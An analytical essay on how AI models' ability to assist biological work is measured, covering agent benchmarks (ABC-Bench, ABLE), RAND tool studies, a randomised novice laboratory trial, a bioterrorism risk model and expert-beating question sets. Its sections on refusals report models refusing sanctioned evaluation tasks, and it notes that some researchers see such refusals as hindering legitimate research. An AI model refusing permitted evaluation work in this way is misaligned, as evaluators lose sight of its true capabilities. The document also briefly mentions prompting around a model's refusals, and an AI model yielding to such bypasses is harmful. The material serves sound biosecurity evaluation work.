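When OpenAI decided how to treat ChatGPT agent in July 2025, several of its main biology tests were still sets of questions. A question set measures only a single turn of conversation, as Cai pointed out, so it can miss much of what a model can do with tools over many steps. An agent that doesn't know an answer may find it online, and one that writes a faulty program may read the error message and fix it.

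Question sets can also make an agent look better than it is, because small mistakes add up over a long task. Suppose a task has 20 steps and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, it completes all 20 steps without a mistake only 36% of the time. Its success rate rises to 60% if it notices and fixes half of its mistakes, and to 90% if it fixes nine in ten. A question set gives some idea of how often the agent gets a single step right, but doesn't measure how well it recovers from mistakes.

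SecureBio built the Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark, or ABC-Bench, to test agents on practical work in molecular biology. Anthropic and OpenAI used it on their models in 2025. The paper *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), which came out in June, explains the benchmark's design principles and reports tests of eight models.

### Three tasks on one pathway

Liu and colleagues wanted the tasks to correspond to steps along one pathway to harm, so that the results together would give some evidence about the whole pathway, though the benchmark leaves out most of it. DNA suppliers can make only fairly short pieces, so a biologist who wants a long sequence orders it as fragments with overlapping ends and joins them afterwards. In the fragment design task, the agent receives a sequence and must design the fragments. In the robot task, it writes a program that makes a low-cost laboratory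 robot measure, mix and incubate the liquids so that fragments join. The third task concerns the screening of DNA orders.

A program marks the answers, checking, for instance, whether the fragments would join into exactly the right sequence and whether a supplier could make them. This avoids a weakness of the Virology Capabilities Test, whose answer key records what a few virologists agreed on. Automatic marking is also cheap and repeatable, and SecureBio ran every model ten times on each task.

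But the program checks only the requirements written into it, and it gives partial credit for each one met. A robot script that does everything right except the incubation might earn most of the marks yet produce no DNA. An average score is therefore not a probability of success, and multiplying the three scores would not give the probability of completing all three steps.

### A low median

The human baseline came from biologists with a doctorate or equivalent industry experience. They needed at least one year of molecular biology lab work and two years of Python programming. They had up to five hours per task, earned $200 for each one they finished, and spent 175 hours in all. The intervals below are calculated from the standard errors that Liu and colleagues report, and the model scores exclude refusals.

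| Task | People | Their mean score | 95% interval | Range of model scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragment design | 12 | 0.33 | 0.07 to 0.59 | 0.70 to 1.00 |
| DNA-order screening | 13 | 0.22 | 0.07 to 0.37 | 0.39 to 0.78 |
| Laboratory robot | 9 | 0.20 | 0 to 0.41 | 0.51 to 1.00 |

Liu and colleagues report that all the models outperformed the median person on all three tasks. Even the lowest model score on each task is above the interval for people, though only just for order screening, so small samples alone don't invalidate this result.

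The median person's score was so low on both tasks that a model could beat it by getting almost anything right. On fragment design, three models with scores between 0.70 and 0.75 were ahead of seven of the 12 people, so the other five people must have scored about 0.75 or more. The average for all 12 was only 0.33, and five scores that high account for nearly all of it, so the remaining seven people must have scored close to zero. The published figures fit exactly if seven people scored 0, four scored 0.75 and one scored 1. The order-screening figures follow the same pattern, with about seven of 13 people near zero.

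The people who succeeded are a more useful comparison. They did about as well as several of the models on fragment design, and one apparently matched the best model. The models' lead is more convincing on the robot task, where all but one of the people scored below every model.

Difficulty with programming probably explains many of the zeros. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* says that the experts fell behind most consistently in coding. Before marking, the team corrected simple slips such as wrong indentation, but not errors of logic. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a biologist would normally design fragments by hand or with a dedicated design tool, not by writing a program.

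People and models also did slightly different versions of the tasks. People received more hints about the biology, which should have helped them. But they had to submit a program that could design fragments for any sequence, while the models only had to submit fragments for one given sequence. On the robot task, the models' instructions included testing the script in a simulator before submitting it, while the people's instructions did not mention a simulator. People may also have been short of time, since the 175 hours average nearly five hours per submission, even counting two incomplete submissions that the team did not score.

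Participants could not use AI, a rule SecureBio enforced with screenshots and by comparing their submissions with answers from models. Without this rule, the experiment would partly have compared models with other models. But it also means the baseline describes biologists who program without AI help, which is becoming unusual. Because no one did the tasks together with a model, the results can't show uplift. They suggest that an agent can do some work that would otherwise need a biologist who programs, but a beginner might still not know which work to hand over or whether the result was any good.

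### Scores from models that refuse

Refusals weakened the results more than the small samples did. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every sample of the order-screening task, and the older Claude Opus 4 refused 90%. Liu and colleagues exclude refused samples from the scores, so the three newer models have no score on that task. The claim that every model beat the median person on every task is therefore unsupported for those models on order screening. Cai stated the claim more carefully in his talk, limiting it to models "that don't refuse".

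This is especially unfortunate because SecureBio thinks the order-screening task may be the most relevant to biosecurity. It depends more on biological creativity than the other tasks do, and it is the one where people were most competitive with the AI agents.

Even partial refusals make a score hard to interpret, as the fragment design results show. The last column is calculated from the other two.

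| Model | Samples refused | Score on the rest | Score if refusals count as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28% | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 52% | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 1.00 | 0.42 |

Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first by one scoring method and third by the other. The lower score describes what an ordinary customer would get. The higher score is a fair estimate of the model's ability only if the samples it refused were no harder than the ones it answered. Without that assumption, its true average could be anywhere from 0.42 to 1.00, and the average for a model that refuses everything could be anywhere from 0 to 1.

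A model can also refuse a task and still partly complete it. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5, OpenAI had switched off the biology filter on the interface, but the model still partly or completely refused 23% of the order-screening samples. In most of those cases, it submitted a partly correct answer anyway. Discarding such answers loses evidence of ability, and counting them as zero is worse. Evaluators should record separately whether the model objected and how correct its answer was. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* presents a test that measures both, partly because the company thinks current refusals hinder legitimate research.

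Switching off the outer filter is therefore not enough to measure ability. An evaluator needs the developer to provide a helpful-only version of the model with the filters off. The evaluator also needs the tools that the released product has, a usage limit high enough for many long runs, and records of what the agent did at each step. The evaluator should also test the released version. In return, the developer can reasonably insist on secure computers, access limited to a short list of named staff, and a say in which details stay secret. OpenAI's arrangement with SecureBio for GPT-6.2 Astra came close to this.

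Using prompts to get around a public model's refusals is a poor substitute. A failed attempt doesn't show whether the model has the ability, and a successful one may make the model's answers worse.

### Three assemblies in a laboratory

A script that works in a simulator may fail on a real robot, so in June 2025 SecureBio had OpenAI's o4-mini-high, then among the leading models, run a DNA assembly in a laboratory. An assistant gave the model the instructions from a commercial kit, told it where the liquids were and how concentrated the DNA was, and sent it webcam photos of the robot. The model worked out the volumes and wrote the robot's program.

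When the program would not run, the assistant copied the error message back to the model and asked for a correction. Most of the errors were faulty commands or wrong equipment names, and the model consistently fixed them on the first attempt. Once a program ran, nobody changed it. The team did this three times, and sequencing confirmed that the DNA had assembled correctly each time.

This is good evidence that agents that do well on the robot task can write code that works on a physical machine, at least with someone there to report errors. The model did better in the laboratory than in the simulator. Liu and colleagues suspect this is because it did not always check its work in the simulator, whereas in the laboratory it had to keep revising until the program ran. If so, the automated test understated what the model could do with a patient assistant who needed little programming expertise.

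Three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 30%. The assembly was a standard one and used a commercial kit that usually works, so the experiment tested the programming, not the design of the DNA. The assistant had a laboratory with a robot already set up. Nobody attempted the same job without a model, so it is unclear how much time or skill the model saved. The robot also removed the need for manual dexterity, so the experiment provides no evidence about people who have to do the work themselves. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* studied such people that summer.

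### Agents that use biological models

Some of the most powerful software in biology is AI. AlphaFold 3, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins and the complexes they form, and other models propose new protein sequences. Using these models takes specialised skill, so a language model that could operate them might make them available to many more people.

SecureBio's second agent benchmark, *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues, 2026), tests this. It divides a project to redesign a viral protein into one planning task and eight practical ones, such as finding a known structure, running a design model and picking the best results. All nine tasks take place on a computer, and the paper withholds the virus's name and the aim of the redesign. Eleven experts did three of the tasks, again without AI.

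| Task | Experts' time limit | Experts | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning the project | 1 hour | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Running a design model | 4 hours | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Choosing the best designs | 2 hours | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

These experts did far better than the ones in ABC-Bench, especially at running the design model, where the seven who had used such software before averaged 0.94. The planning result is the least reliable of the three. Claude Sonnet 4 graded all the models' plans, including its own. The score also leaves out technical details, on which the models' plans were much weaker, because people often had no time to write them down.

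Gemini 3 Pro was the only model to get a perfect score at least once in ten runs on each of the eight practical tasks, which Cai and colleagues call "workflow success". The term overstates what the model could do, because its success rates on the two hardest tasks were 30% each, and multiplying all eight rates gives a chance of about 3% that it would complete the whole sequence in one attempt. That estimate is generous in some respects, since each task began with the correct results of the earlier ones and with the software already installed. Someone could run the agent many times, but would then need to recognise which run had succeeded.

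Low scores on ABLE can mislead too. DeepSeek V3.2 averaged only 0.29 at running the design model because it usually stopped before finishing. In the few runs it completed, it averaged 0.97. Better instructions, or software that prompted it to continue, might have closed much of that gap, so the 0.29 is better evidence of how well the agent was set up than of what it understood.

Seven of the 15 models, all from Anthropic and OpenAI, refused every task. Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, therefore has one of the two best results, while its successors' scores are missing. This makes the table misleading as a history of progress, because Anthropic's models appear to have stopped improving.

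### A harmless protein as a substitute

RAND partly avoided the refusals by including a harmless version of a task. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models. One exercise asked agents to use a specialised model to redesign either a viral protein or a harmless fluorescent one that laboratories often use as a marker. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 refused the viral version or ran into content filters, but they rarely refused the harmless version and generally did well on it.

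So evaluators can learn something about a strong model's skill with biological software without special access. But the substitute was easier, because the data for the fluorescent protein were all in one place, while the data for the viral protein were spread over two databases and agents often failed to combine them. Lee and colleagues checked whether an agent had operated the software sensibly, not whether the new protein would work. The exercise was also too easy to show whether closed models were better than models anyone can download.

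A separate test measured whether models could choose the right software. Most models scored above 80% on multiple-choice questions about what particular programs do, but scores fell to roughly 30% to 70% when the questions described a realistic design problem. Refusals caused part of the drop, though models that answered nearly every question also did worse.

Adding biological information to the instructions did not reliably help the agents operate the software, because they often failed through mistakes in handling data. Lee and colleagues think many of these failures would disappear if a person, even one who did not know the software, checked the agent's work and asked questions. They did not test this, but SecureBio's experience with the robot is consistent with it. A test of an agent working alone may therefore understate what a careful user could do with that agent.

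RAND had also tested eight agents on designing DNA segments and working with a benchtop machine that makes DNA. All eight produced biologically coherent designs in some attempts, according to ThinkTankWeekly's *Bridging the Digital to Physical Divide* (2026). Success in some attempts is an easy standard, and Gryphon's questioning of Claude in 2023 met the same one.

In July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* called for testing agents and biological software together, because the combination may have capabilities that separate tests would miss. It also recommended checking whether an agent could rebuild a restricted program from published papers. These combinations are the right thing to test, but there are a great many of them. Lee and colleagues cite a count of more than 1,100 AI-enabled biological tools released since 2019, so testing ten language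 models with each tool would mean over 11,000 pairs, not counting projects that use two tools together. RAND chose two tools that an existing risk index had marked for immediate attention.

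## The 2025 laboratory trial with novices

Sceptics of AI-assisted bioterrorism object that making a virus is physical work that takes hands-on skill, a working laboratory and repeated attempts after failure, none of which a chatbot supplies. Evaluators cannot answer this objection with question sets, planning exercises or computer tasks.

### Hands and equipment

In June 2025, when nearly all the companies' tests were still text-based, Ho and Berg split the objection into two parts. The first is about somatic tacit knowledge, which people acquire only by doing something with their own hands, and the second is about infrastructure. They quote virology experts who describe suitable laboratories as "expensive to assemble and operate, and difficult to acquire without being noticed".

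Both objections have replies. Ho and Berg noted that specialists who discuss the risks of synthetic virology mention manual skill but don't treat it as the main obstacle, and that much tacit knowledge isn't manual. Many people already have access to a laboratory. Ho and Berg thought the objections had some merit but did not rule out the danger, and that only physical trials were likely to settle the question.

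SecureBio has since replied more confidently in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), which ranks laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. They estimate that a beginner needs days to learn basic manual techniques with supervision and weeks without it, weeks to months to run a whole procedure reliably, and years of experience to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented. They argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills, and point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology in 2022. Those graduates had teachers and working laboratories, so the number shows that people can learn the skills, but not that someone could learn them alone. The disagreement is about whether a dangerous project can avoid the skills that take years to learn.

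### Eight weeks at the bench

The largest public attempt to test this began on 26 June 2025. Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit Active Site in Cambridge, Massachusetts, describe it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory.

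The team randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Everyone first had four hours of training in how to use a language model. The team blocked search engines' AI-written summaries for the internet-only group.

The five tasks represented the stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to measure small volumes accurately, keep cells alive, assemble DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure a quantity of RNA. The materials were safe, and the tasks did not form one working process. Participants received a goal for each task but no method, and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Staff gave no technical help, and participants could try as often as they liked.

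The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from. That mattered because the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include all three companies, was one of the funders. The team had also registered completion of the three middle tasks as its main outcome in advance.

### Nine people out of 153

Five participants with only the internet and four with models completed all three core tasks. The table's counts for individual tasks are calculated from the published ratios.

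| Task | Internet only (76 people) | Internet and models (77 people) | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 59 (78%) | 63 (82%) | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Keeping cells alive | 42 (55%) | 53 (69%) | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Assembling DNA | 14 (18%) | 12 (16%) | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 9 (12%) | 14 (18%) | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| Measuring RNA | 5 (7%) | 8 (10%) | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |
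| **All three core tasks** | **5 (6.6%)** | **4 (5.2%)** | **0.79** | **0.24 to 2.62** |

There were only nine successes in total, so there is very little to compare. If one of the five people who succeeded without a model had failed, and one more person with a model had succeeded, the ratio would have been 1.23 instead of 0.79. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also points out that one or two lucky participants could swing the result.

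The team had expected many more successes. It chose the size of the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models would finish. Experts and forecasters in a companion survey predicted 12% and 27%. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It would have needed about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

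Hong and colleagues suggest that the procedures were much harder for novices than their pilot tests had indicated. Their planning estimate for keeping cells alive, 53%, was almost exactly right. In the other two core tasks, they had expected 58.5% and 42% of the internet group to succeed, but only 18% and 12% did.

The trial is more informative about the difference between the groups than about the ratio. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −9.9 to +6.9 percentage points, which excludes the 21.6-point rise the team had planned for, but the interval for the ratio includes the planned ratio of 2.15.

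The same people also succeeded at both tasks more often than expected by chance. If skill at assembling DNA were unrelated to skill at producing the virus, about four people across both groups would have managed both, but at least nine did. Some participants were evidently much more able or persistent than the rest, and a group average is a poor guide to their performance.

### The 1.4-fold estimate

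Because the main outcome provided so little information, Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian analysis, which starts with a wide range of plausible effects and uses the data to narrow it. Their analysis allowed skill to vary between participants and the effect of AI help to vary between tasks, but assumed that the effects on different tasks were related. The estimate for a task with few successes could therefore draw on data from a task like cell culture, where 95 people succeeded.

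For a new task of the same general kind, the analysis predicts that people with models would succeed 1.42 times as often as people without them. If its assumptions hold, there is a 95% chance that the true ratio is between 0.74 and 2.62, and an 85.5% chance that it is above 1.

The team turned to this analysis only after low completion rates had weakened the planned ones, and five tasks provide little evidence of how much an effect varies between tasks. The assumption that the effects are related is also doubtful, because the models may have helped with cells but not with DNA. The ratio of 1.42 is for a single task. For the core sequence, the same analysis estimated a ratio of only 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, whereas multiplying 1.42 out over three tasks would give 2.9.

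### Getting further without finishing

Partial progress gives better evidence that the models helped. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 of 22 independent comparisons would be, because nobody can reach the fifth step of a task without passing the first four, and the same people did every task. In a separate analysis of how far people got in each task, the estimated probability that models helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

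Models helped most clearly in cell culture. People with models succeeded about six days earlier on average and typically needed three attempts instead of four. By the end, 69% of them had succeeded, against 55% of people without models, a difference that just missed statistical significance even with a one-sided test (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant, at 80% against 62.5%. The team did not correct for having tested several tasks, which is defensible when each involves a separate skill but makes one low p-value less convincing. Hong and colleagues write that models "did improve" performance in cell culture, but "probably improved" would fit the evidence better.

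### Wrong answers at the computer

Participants with models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but heavier users did no better at cell culture than lighter ones. Four in ten never uploaded a picture, although much of the work depended on judging how something looked. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between the second week and the eighth, participants with models became somewhat less confident in them, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped.

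The results were disappointing because the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", as Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. In the DNA task, people with models requested their first materials sooner than the internet group but did not request the correct ones any sooner.

More than a year after the trial, SecureBio and RAND went back through the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the part of the DNA task that participants did at a computer, where they chose which pieces to join and how to join them. The original analysis had counted 56 people with models as requesting the right pieces, but many of them had also requested several extra pieces and then used the wrong ones. By their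 last attempt, only 29 people had both the right pieces and a suitable method. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, a rate of 41%, compared with 21% if the same 12 are divided by all 56.

So bad advice held this group back, as well as poor lab technique. If all 60 people who requested any materials had chosen correctly and then succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have finished. That is 32% of the whole group, compared with 18% of the internet group. This estimate is generous, because the people who chose correctly were probably more able than those who did not. The internet group also found the task hard, which bad advice from models can't explain.

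The result contrasts sharply with the computer-based trial by Zhang and colleagues. Their headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, and accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%. One of their largest gains was on SecureBio's fragment design task, where novices with models scored 0.78 and novices without them scored 0.17. Designing DNA fragments and choosing them from a list are similar tasks, yet models helped a great deal in the computer-based trial and not at all in the laboratory trial. Differences in the models, instructions and answer format could each explain some of this. Even in the computer-based trial, novices with models scored slightly lower than those without them on a long virology exercise, at 0.53 against 0.58.

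### Three readings of the same trial

Many readers took the result to mean that models gave no real help. Hindustan Times concluded that the models still needed to improve as laboratory assistants. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, some people saw the trial as proof that tacit knowledge protects against misuse, while others thought the models of mid-2025 were not good enough.

Hong and colleagues preferred a middle reading, that models did not substantially increase completion but gave a modest benefit. A third reading is that the test was too hard to show whether models helped. Active Site leaned partly toward this reading, saying that the data suggested "with some confidence" that there was no large effect, but that a bigger sample would be needed to measure the effect's size. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, calls the evidence on laboratory tasks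 mixed.

The second reading is right about the trial as a whole, though the third is right about the main outcome. "No real help" is the hardest to defend, because nine successes don't settle the question and people with models did better on some steps.

The trial's results only partly support the sceptics' objection. Cell culture relies on careful handling and a trained eye, and Hong and colleagues note that people traditionally learn it from a mentor. Yet more than half of the internet group taught themselves to do it within 156 hours, which supports Jia and colleagues' view that basic skills are easy to acquire. It was also the task where models helped most visibly, whereas they failed at comparing DNA sequences, which needs no manual skill. But few people completed the longer tasks with or without a model, so eight weeks was not enough for most novices to get through the whole sequence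 of tasks.

The trial did not test the other half of the objection. Hong and colleagues provided a stocked laboratory, so participants did not have to set one up or obtain materials. The researchers also simplified the DNA task. These choices made the trial easier than a real attempt, but it was harder in other ways because participants could not study outside the sessions or ask anyone for advice.

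The trial also excluded anyone with more than two weeks' experience in the main techniques, which left out the partly trained people who may gain most. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that experts from adjacent fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge.

### Smaller laboratory studies

Earlier laboratory studies were much smaller. In July 2024, OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, began testing how well GPT-4o could help people with standard laboratory work. In *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks*, Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues (2024) listed the tasks as growing cells, separating components in a centrifuge and introducing genetic material into an organism. They called the project one of only a handful of such efforts and thought governments needed to do much more.

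Los Alamos's later pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, used OpenAI's o1 and had ten participants. Los Alamos funded the study, and OpenAI provided the model. Participants with the model did somewhat better, but the difference was not statistically significant. A trial this small was unlikely to produce a significant result. For example, if four of five people succeeded with a model and only one of five without it, a gap at least that favourable to the model would still arise by chance about 10% of the time.

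According to Hindustan Times, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in December 2025 that major models could reliably write protocols for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments. That finding concerns written instructions, and the Active Site trial showed how much can go wrong when people try to carry out even good instructions. Hong and colleagues cite the institute's report among the earlier hands-on studies, which they describe as small (at most ten participants), short, or both.

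The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a reprint of a Financial Times article, reports that Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biology, considers a complete test impossible because it would require someone to build a real weapon.

### Results for last year's models

The trial ended on 22 August 2025, and the paper came out on 18 February 2026. Participants had mostly used models such as Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5, with GPT-5 available for about the last two weeks. Before the paper came out, Anthropic had published a system card for Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI had published one for GPT-5.3-Codex. The results covered only an earlier generation of models, so a company deciding whether to release either new model could not learn from the trial what it would do for beginners.

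Money was not the main cause of the delay. METR (2026) puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million, compared with $2.9 million for LAB-Bench and $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test. The trial also took a team of four more than a year. METR expects later trials to go faster now that people know how to run them, and suggests companies could fund them jointly or government institutes could run them.

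Ho and Berg had suggested repeating such studies every six months or so. Even then, the newest result would often describe a model that its maker had already replaced. A quicker supplement is to give new models the questions that novices asked in an old trial. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that misled participants, and that they answer badly written questions better. Rodriguez and colleagues also expect future trials to find more uplift, which is plausible. But the replay shows only that the advice has improved, and another trial is needed to test whether novices would follow it and manage the work.

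### From uplift to risk

A larger trial might find that a model enables, say, ten more people in every hundred to produce a virus. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) tried to work out what that would mean for the world. He wrote the report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research non-profit, and was also a senior author of the Active Site trial.

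Righetti's model covers only epidemics started by an individual or a very small group. It multiplies six quantities: the number of people of a given type, the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share nobody would catch or stop, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does. He made separate estimates for about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and 200 million others. In the AI scenario, language models teach laboratory skills and help people plan an attack.

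| Estimate | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biologists able to make a virus | 20% | 40% |
| Science graduates able to make one | 1% | 11% |
| Others able to make one | 0.1% | 1% |
| Capable science graduates who would try in a year | 0.03 per million | 0.06 per million |
| Chance of such an epidemic in a year | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 | 14,000 |

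Righetti values the 12,000 additional deaths at about $100 billion a year, the level OpenAI defines as severe harm in its framework. These figures apply only if nobody adds further safeguards.

The ten-point rise is the only change in the table that a trial with graduates could measure directly. Righetti also assumed that twice as many capable graduates would try, and no experiment can test that. Without that doubling, the AI-assisted risk is more than 40% lower in a rough calculation with his rounded inputs. He also had to estimate how much models would help the other two groups. Applying a trial's result to 20 million people assumes that volunteers who come to a laboratory on weekdays for eight weeks are typical of that population.

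The assumed rise among science graduates, from 1% to 11%, is elevenfold. If the true baseline were 6.6%, the share of Active Site's internet group that completed the core tasks, a ten-point rise would multiply it by only about 2.5. Two million more graduates would become capable in either case, so the added danger from this group depends much less on the baseline than the ratio does.

Righetti is very uncertain about his estimates. His 90% range for the yearly chance of an epidemic with AI help runs from 0.15% to 13%, and the lower end equals his central estimate without AI. Six experts and five forecasters reviewed the report and gave their own estimates, with medians of 2,000 deaths without AI help and 8,000 with it. These roughly agree with Righetti's, though the reviewers had seen his model and may have stayed close to his numbers. Even this modest disagreement matters for policy, because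 the reviewers' additional 6,000 deaths would amount to about $50 billion of harm at his valuation, half of OpenAI's level for severe harm.

The model is still useful because people who use it have to state which assumption they disagree about. It also gives researchers a definite effect to test for in trials. The upper end of Active Site's interval for the difference in success was +6.9 points, so on those tasks the models of mid-2025 fell short of the ten-point mark, though they may have reached about two-thirds of it. A trial with about 125 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a true ten-point rise from 6.6%. If costs grew in proportion to the number of participants, that trial would cost about $3 million.

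## Tests for models that outperform the experts

The Active Site trial measured how much models help beginners. In comparisons with experts, few people were left who could outscore the models. In June 2026, SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol outscored every human specialist on all four of SecureBio's question sets, as earlier OpenAI models had.

Donoughe wrote in his farewell post a month later that once a model knows more than the best experts, nobody can supply the correct answers to the test questions. Evaluators had relied on some specialists to write the questions and others to check the answers.

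An invented true-or-false test shows what goes wrong. Experts wrote the answer key, and it is right for 90% of the questions.

| Model | Questions it really gets right | Score against the key |
|---|---|---|
| Makes its own mistakes, unrelated to the experts' | 90% | 82% |
| Makes no mistakes | 100% | 90% |
| Agrees with the experts on everything, including their mistakes | 90% | 100% |

If an answer key contains the experts' mistakes, a model that answers every question correctly will score lower than one that copies the experts. This hardly mattered while models were much weaker than the people who wrote the key, because most disagreements were the model's errors. On several older tests, scores have levelled off well below 100%. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* takes this as a sign of saturation and of errors in the tests. Its author wrote that evaluators were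 using up the "last drops" of expert consensus.

### World Class Biology

One response is to find harder questions. SecureBio's World Class Biology has 96 questions, grouped into 46 research scenarios and covering areas such as experimental design and reasoning from one species to another. The model answers in free text, and a rubric lists the points the answer must contain and the errors it must avoid. When Reflection AI ran the test, three language models voted on whether each answer met the rubric. SecureBio keeps the questions private.

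Biologists with doctorates score under 15% on the test. In his afterword to Donoughe's post, Mueller explained that success often depends on insights that are unpublished or hard to search for. He compared the test to FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, and said the test was meant to detect when a model can stand in for a scientist with rare, specialised expertise.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68%. Kimi K3 scored 47.9%, the highest of the 13 open-weight models that Reflection AI tested, so models that anyone can download also beat the biologists by a wide margin.

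The experts' low score makes the test look further beyond human knowledge than it is. Someone had to know the answer to each question to write the rubric, so the test can't show that a model knows something no specialist knows. If 48 specialists each wrote two questions and could answer only those, each would score 2%, but together they would score 100%. A model that scores 68% answers more of the questions than any one specialist could, which would matter to someone who can't recruit a team.

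The scores are also imprecise. With 96 questions, the margin of error for a score of 68% is about nine percentage points, and somewhat more because questions in the same scenario are related. SecureBio reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored about nine points higher than GPT-5.5, which implies about 59% for the older model, but in April it had given a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 a score of 53.2%. That gap of about six points is two-thirds as large as the improvement between the two models, though a different version or setup could explain it. Some of the human comparisons also rest on few answers. One specialist outperformed GPT-5.5 on questions in their own field but had answered only two.

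### The second Virology Capabilities Test

Mueller also wrote in July that a successor to the Virology Capabilities Test was "soon to be released". It came out on 24 July, and Reflection AI used it to test Beam.

The new version makes shortcuts harder but doesn't extend the test's range. It keeps the all-or-nothing format, virologists still wrote and reviewed the questions, and experts score about the same on it. A cleaner test was worth having, but it will run into Donoughe's problem at about the same point as the old one.

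### Letting an experiment decide

Donoughe proposed setting tasks that people can't do but can check. In mathematics, someone who could not have found a proof may still be able to verify it. In biology, a model can predict the result of an experiment that nobody has run, and researchers can then run the experiment to check the prediction. Donoughe wrote that "nature itself can serve as the adjudicator". *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* had discussed the same idea in 2025, and protein scientists have long held a contest, CASP, to predict structures that laboratories have not yet published.

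Suppose a baking school wants to know which spices slow down yeast. It plans to make six doughs with each of five spices and six plain doughs, then measure how far they rise in two hours. Before anyone mixes the dough, the organisers set a written rule that a spice counts as slowing the yeast if its doughs rise at least 20% less on average than the plain ones. A model and an experienced baker each give a probability that each spice will meet this rule, and the organisers date and seal the forecasts.

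The plain doughs then rise by 100 millilitres on average and the cinnamon doughs by 70. That is 30% less, so the answer for cinnamon is yes. The organisers score each forecast by squaring the gap between the probability and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. The model's forecast for cinnamon was 80%, so its score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. Forecasters call this a Brier score, and lower is better.

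| Spice | Model's forecast | Baker's forecast | Did it slow the yeast? | Model's score | Baker's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cinnamon | 80% | 60% | Yes | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Clove | 90% | 70% | Yes | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ginger | 30% | 40% | No | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Nutmeg | 70% | 30% | No | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Caraway | 20% | 50% | No | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| **Average** | | | | **0.13** | **0.15** |

A third person who knew only that 40% of the spices in earlier experiments slowed the yeast could answer 40% every time and average 0.24. The model and the baker both did better, so they both knew something useful.

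Nobody needed to know the answers in advance, and a model better than every baker alive would get full credit. The model also couldn't have memorised the results, because they didn't exist when it made its forecasts.

But five spices are too few to show whether the model is better than the baker. Without nutmeg, the model would have averaged 0.05 and the baker 0.17. A convincing comparison needs many more experiments, and each takes money and time. A bad batch of yeast could also give the wrong answer, which is why the school makes six doughs of each kind. Some outcomes may also be unpredictable. If a result is as uncertain as a coin toss, even a perfect forecaster can do no better than predict 50%, which scores 0.25. A poor average may therefore come from a weak model or from a subject that nobody could predict.

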